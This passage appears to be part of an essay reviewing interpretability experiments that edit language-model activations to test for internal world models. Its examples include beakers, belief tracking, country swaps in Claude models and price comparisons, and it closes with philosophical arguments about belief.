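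Because ordinary text comes without ground truth, researchers write short stories whose facts they control, or ask about undisputed facts, such as the capital of Texas. The probes that read latitudes from Llama-2 also relied on undisputed facts. In the more informative experiments, researchers also edit the representations they find.

### Two empty beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas ran an experiment of this kind in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a year before the first Othello results. They used BART and T5, two models with an encoder that reads a whole text at once and a decoder that writes the continuation. Each text in one of their data sets, Alchemy, states what several beakers contain and then gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing, without restating the contents afterwards. They trained both models a little further to predict the next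 instruction in such texts, and then fitted linear probes to predict what each beaker held at the end.

The probe on T5 was right about 75.5 percent of beakers, while assuming that nothing had changed would be right about 62.7 percent. The probe got every beaker right in 14.3 percent of texts, which the no-change rule never did. Most of the gain came from T5's original training on ordinary text. When T5 had no extra training on beakers, the probe still scored 74.1 percent, while the best network trained only on beakers scored 62.8 percent. In a second data set, drawn from text-based games about exploring rooms, the probe on T5 recovered the complete state 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the no-change rule.

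For the edit, the researchers wrote two texts that began with the same beakers. One ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. Because the encoder reads the whole text at once, its activations at the opening description of a beaker can reflect what happens to that beaker later. The researchers copied the second beaker's activations from the text that drains it into the text that drains the first. This should give the decoder a situation with both beakers empty, which neither text describes. After the edit, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent after the edit, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent for the unedited texts.

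So these models had some record of the beakers, and used it. But the copied activations may have encoded "someone just drained this" rather than "this is empty". Each beaker lost its contents in a single step, so both readings predict the same instructions. Refilling the drained beaker from another one before the edit would have distinguished the two readings. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the represented state or from later processing.

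### What Bob thinks is in the cup

Four years later, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a whole algorithm and tested it step by step. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer for what he believes is in the cup is "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and tested each edit on 80 cases, all built from stories the model answers correctly.

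According to the researchers, the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags of the character and container that go with it. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, attention matches their tags with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's tag, "second". Another match then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these matches a lookback.

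To test the last step, they paired a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, with one whose answer was "tea", the first drink. The tea story introduced the characters in the opposite order and used different drinks. They copied the activations at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. From about layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. That answer is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it because the activations at those layers mean "the first drink". The carry swap that turned 68 into 78 followed the same logic.

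Another set of edits concerned what the characters could see. When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the answer about her cup changes from "unknown" to the drink. Copying activations at that sentence from a story where he can see her produced this change in layers 10 to 23. Copying activations at the question and answer produced it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the change appeared only when both edits were made together. A lookback explains this pattern, since two tags can't match if only one has changed. The researchers couldn't work out exactly what the model retrieves here, because stories with two characters leave too many possibilities.

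These tags correspond to relations in the story, and the answers depend on them, so they meet the requirement that the correspondence be used. But they are an odd sort of world model, because order of mention is a fact about the text rather than about Bob or Carla. The model seems to keep an indexed record of the story and work out a character's belief when asked, instead of maintaining a list of who believes what. Prakash and colleagues think this makes sense for a system that can't predict which question is coming. The stories also don't test transitions much, because each character fills a container once and nobody changes its contents.

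### From Austin to Sacramento

Anthropic has run similar edits on its Claude models, which people use every day. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

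The researchers built a replacement for the network's feedforward layers out of 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which. They found two routes from Dallas to "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and there was also a more direct route that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas led it to output other state capitals, while suppressing those for naming a capital led it to output words that weren't capitals. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required activating their features more strongly.

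Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successes to write about. The replacement model reproduces the network imperfectly. It also takes the original attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. The Dallas example shows that the two-step route exists, but it is little evidence of how often a model takes such a route.

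### Spiders, ants and a passage in Spanish

In July 2026 Anthropic published success rates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they computed

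$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in that vector on the final vectors at the same token and later ones, over a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the network's final output step gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not what it does in one sentence.

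Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer became 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping produced the answer that fit the substituted concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

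The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would have inserted a new answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The spider swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number.

They next tested whether one edit works for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the Chinese ones. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Swaps failed more often when the original concept's direction had been only weakly active. The model may handle small numbers in another format, as GPT-J seems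 to do with its helix.

The France result is the closest match in these deployed models to the shared board in Othello-GPT, because several different answers depend on one structure. It is weaker evidence for a world model than the Othello edits are. A set of tables indexed by country would also switch to Beijing, Chinese and Asia if someone changed the index to China. The questions are also about fixed facts, so the swaps can't show that the model represents transitions between states.

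In one experiment, editing a language model's activations changed its answers about a passage but not how it continued the passage, a difference that a single question would have missed. The passage was in Spanish, and the edit replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the accompanying question. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The edit didn't touch the passage itself, so the model may have taken the language directly from the Spanish words. A related experiment edited every token. Changing the represented length of a line from the forties to the sixties changed the number the model reported, from 46 to 65 in one case, but not where it broke lines.

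So the model can hold the same fact in more than one form and use different forms for different tasks. An experimenter who finds and edits one form could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others. Gurnee and colleagues also note that their method can name only concepts with single-token names, that some of its readings make no sense to them, and that they can't predict which tasks will rely on these directions. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three fit together. The lookbacks in the stories about Bob and Carla do explain how a model links a person to a drink, though only for two people and two drinks.

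### When the prices change currency

A good account of a network should also help to predict how it handles inputs that weren't used to develop the account. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that it compares the price with each bound and combines the results, and had located the activations that hold the results of these comparisons.

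For each new prompt, the researchers copied those activations into prompts the model had answered correctly. If the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions, they judged the model's answer to the new prompt probably correct. The usual alternative is a probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

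| Method | Ordinary prices | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe at the activations that hold the comparisons | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Copying the comparisons into solved prompts | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes did best on ordinary prices but lost most of their usefulness when the currency format changed, much as the polynomial through ten points failed at the eleventh. Applying the probe in the right place helped only a little. Testing whether the activations still played the same role helped far more, provided the researchers parsed the answers properly. When they scored only the first few output tokens, this method's score also fell, to 0.624.

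Copying activations was the best method eight times across five tasks and ten kinds of change, including typing errors and rephrased questions. It had no advantage on multiple-choice exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and for which researchers know only a small part of what the model does. The method requires running the model on the new prompt first, so users can learn from it that they shouldn't trust an answer, but not beforehand that a new currency format will cause trouble.

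### A useful sign that works against the rule

Prediction doesn't always require the right mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, the good strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while the bad ones did neither. A network could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it.

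In some networks, attention at the end of an ordinary string sorted the string's positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to each position. Networks with this pattern usually followed the nesting rule on strings like "())(", a kind they had never seen. When the researchers removed the pattern by forcing attention to be uniform, networks with one version of it became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect if they relied on it, but networks with another version became better. In the second group, the pattern was a reliable sign of the nesting rule even though it interfered with applying the rule.

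Li, Kaufmann and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that an interpretation is good enough if it predicts behaviour, whether or not it describes a real cause. They found a useful correlation across a population of networks, but it doesn't identify a cause. The finding is hard to apply to Claude because they needed hundreds of networks trained on similar data to establish it, and they acknowledge that there are no such populations or equally clear rules for larger models. Huang's team was predicting individual answers from one network, so a correlation across networks would not help.

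Editing a large model only on simple prompts can make a mechanism look unimportant when it matters for other inputs. In the bracket networks, making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on unusual strings.

### New problems in mathematics

The strongest models of 2026 solve difficult mathematical problems whose solutions were not in their training data, which a store of memorised answers couldn't do. This is good evidence that training produces methods general enough for new cases, and makes it much harder to argue that these models only recombine familiar phrases.

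Solving a problem is weaker evidence about internal states, partly because these models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They can then read intermediate results from the text instead of keeping them in their activations. Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed the ten most active word directions at each token of Sonnet 4.5, across a range of layers. Its score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote down its steps than when it had to answer at once. A model that writes out its steps may still have a rich internal state, but a correct answer doesn't show how much the model relied on it.

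A correct answer also does not show how far the model's method extends. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) turn olympiad problems into templates. In one, the side lengths of a triangle can vary, and a short program computes the answer for any permitted lengths. They report that variants made from such templates can systematically mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

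Their competition asks entrants to use a model's internals to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve variants of it. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a simple probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With an uncertainty of 7.5 points, the probe barely beats chance. These results are only baselines for entrants to improve on, but they are far below Huang's results on comparing prices, where researchers already had an account of the mechanism.

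### A model of the text or of the world?

A sceptic can accept every edit described so far and still reply that the structures are part of a model of text, because the language model was trained to predict words. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give a careful version of this objection in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state defective. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without error, but would be mistaken to believe it, because truth is the standard for belief. Pretraining shapes internal states only by how well they help to predict text. On this argument, a false state that predicts text well isn't defective, so it isn't a belief.

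They apply this to world models. A network trained only on medieval astronomy books would probably predict them best with a model that puts the Earth at the centre of the planets' orbits, even though that model is wrong about the sky.

But it would still be a world model, because the argument concerns only belief. Nor does a structure's usefulness for predicting text show that the structure is *about* text. Natural selection favored rats that survived and bred, but their place cells represent location, not breeding.

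Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained only on ordinary text. Like Williams, they think that later training on human ratings can make truth part of the standard, and that a model trained this way can therefore have beliefs. One might worry that raters can reward only what they think is true. When they are wrong, they reward false answers, and they can't tell when this is happening.

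Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* responds to the cruder claim that language models just match patterns. Kelly argues, much as Millière and Buckner do with the piano, that the phrase describes what training rewards, not the system that results. Yet Kelly also thinks something is lost in training. A witness who says the cup was full can point to when they saw it, but a model can produce the same sentence without any link to particular evidence. Hofweber and colleagues make a related point with animal tracks in snow. We can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, although the snow has no knowledge of it.

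This is a good reason to be careful with a model's claims about the world at large, but it applies less well to situations described in the prompt. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the edits show that the output depends on a particular piece of evidence, the sentence about who could see whom.

### One edit, many contexts

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't settle what a network believes by inspecting its internals unless they also observe its behaviour in many settings. They start from other philosophers' four conditions for a belief-like state: it is usually true, it fits with the network's other states, it takes the same form across subjects, and it guides output. Researchers have had mixed success in finding a direction for truth that meets these conditions. An early probe failed on sentences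 containing "not". Later probes did better, and one team concluded that models have two directions for truth, one general and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could settle the matter even if they generalised perfectly. A probe trained on true and false sentences might be detecting "widely believed by experts" instead of "true", since the two labels agree on nearly every sentence anyone would put in a data set. A probe also can't easily separate belief from acceptance. A barrister, for example, may treat a client's innocence as settled in court while privately doubting it. Belief and acceptance both guide what a speaker says, and both have to be reasonably consistent. One can tell them apart by changing the stakes or the evidence and checking whether the speaker still makes the claim.

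Friedman and Duede's argument is about belief, but their recommendation to combine behavioural tests with edits to the model applies to world models too. The French swap looked like a complete success when the researchers asked the model about the passage, but when they changed the task, the model could still continue in Spanish. Behavioural tests alone wouldn't have been enough either, because the unedited model did all the tasks correctly. Applying one edit under several tasks is a simple way to combine the two.

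The experiments on described situations haven't gone that far. The beaker edits changed which instruction a model wrote next, and the edits to the stories about Bob and Carla changed its answers to questions. Claude treated those two kinds of task very differently, so it is unclear whether Llama would use the same tags to write the next line of the story, in which Bob reaches for the cup.
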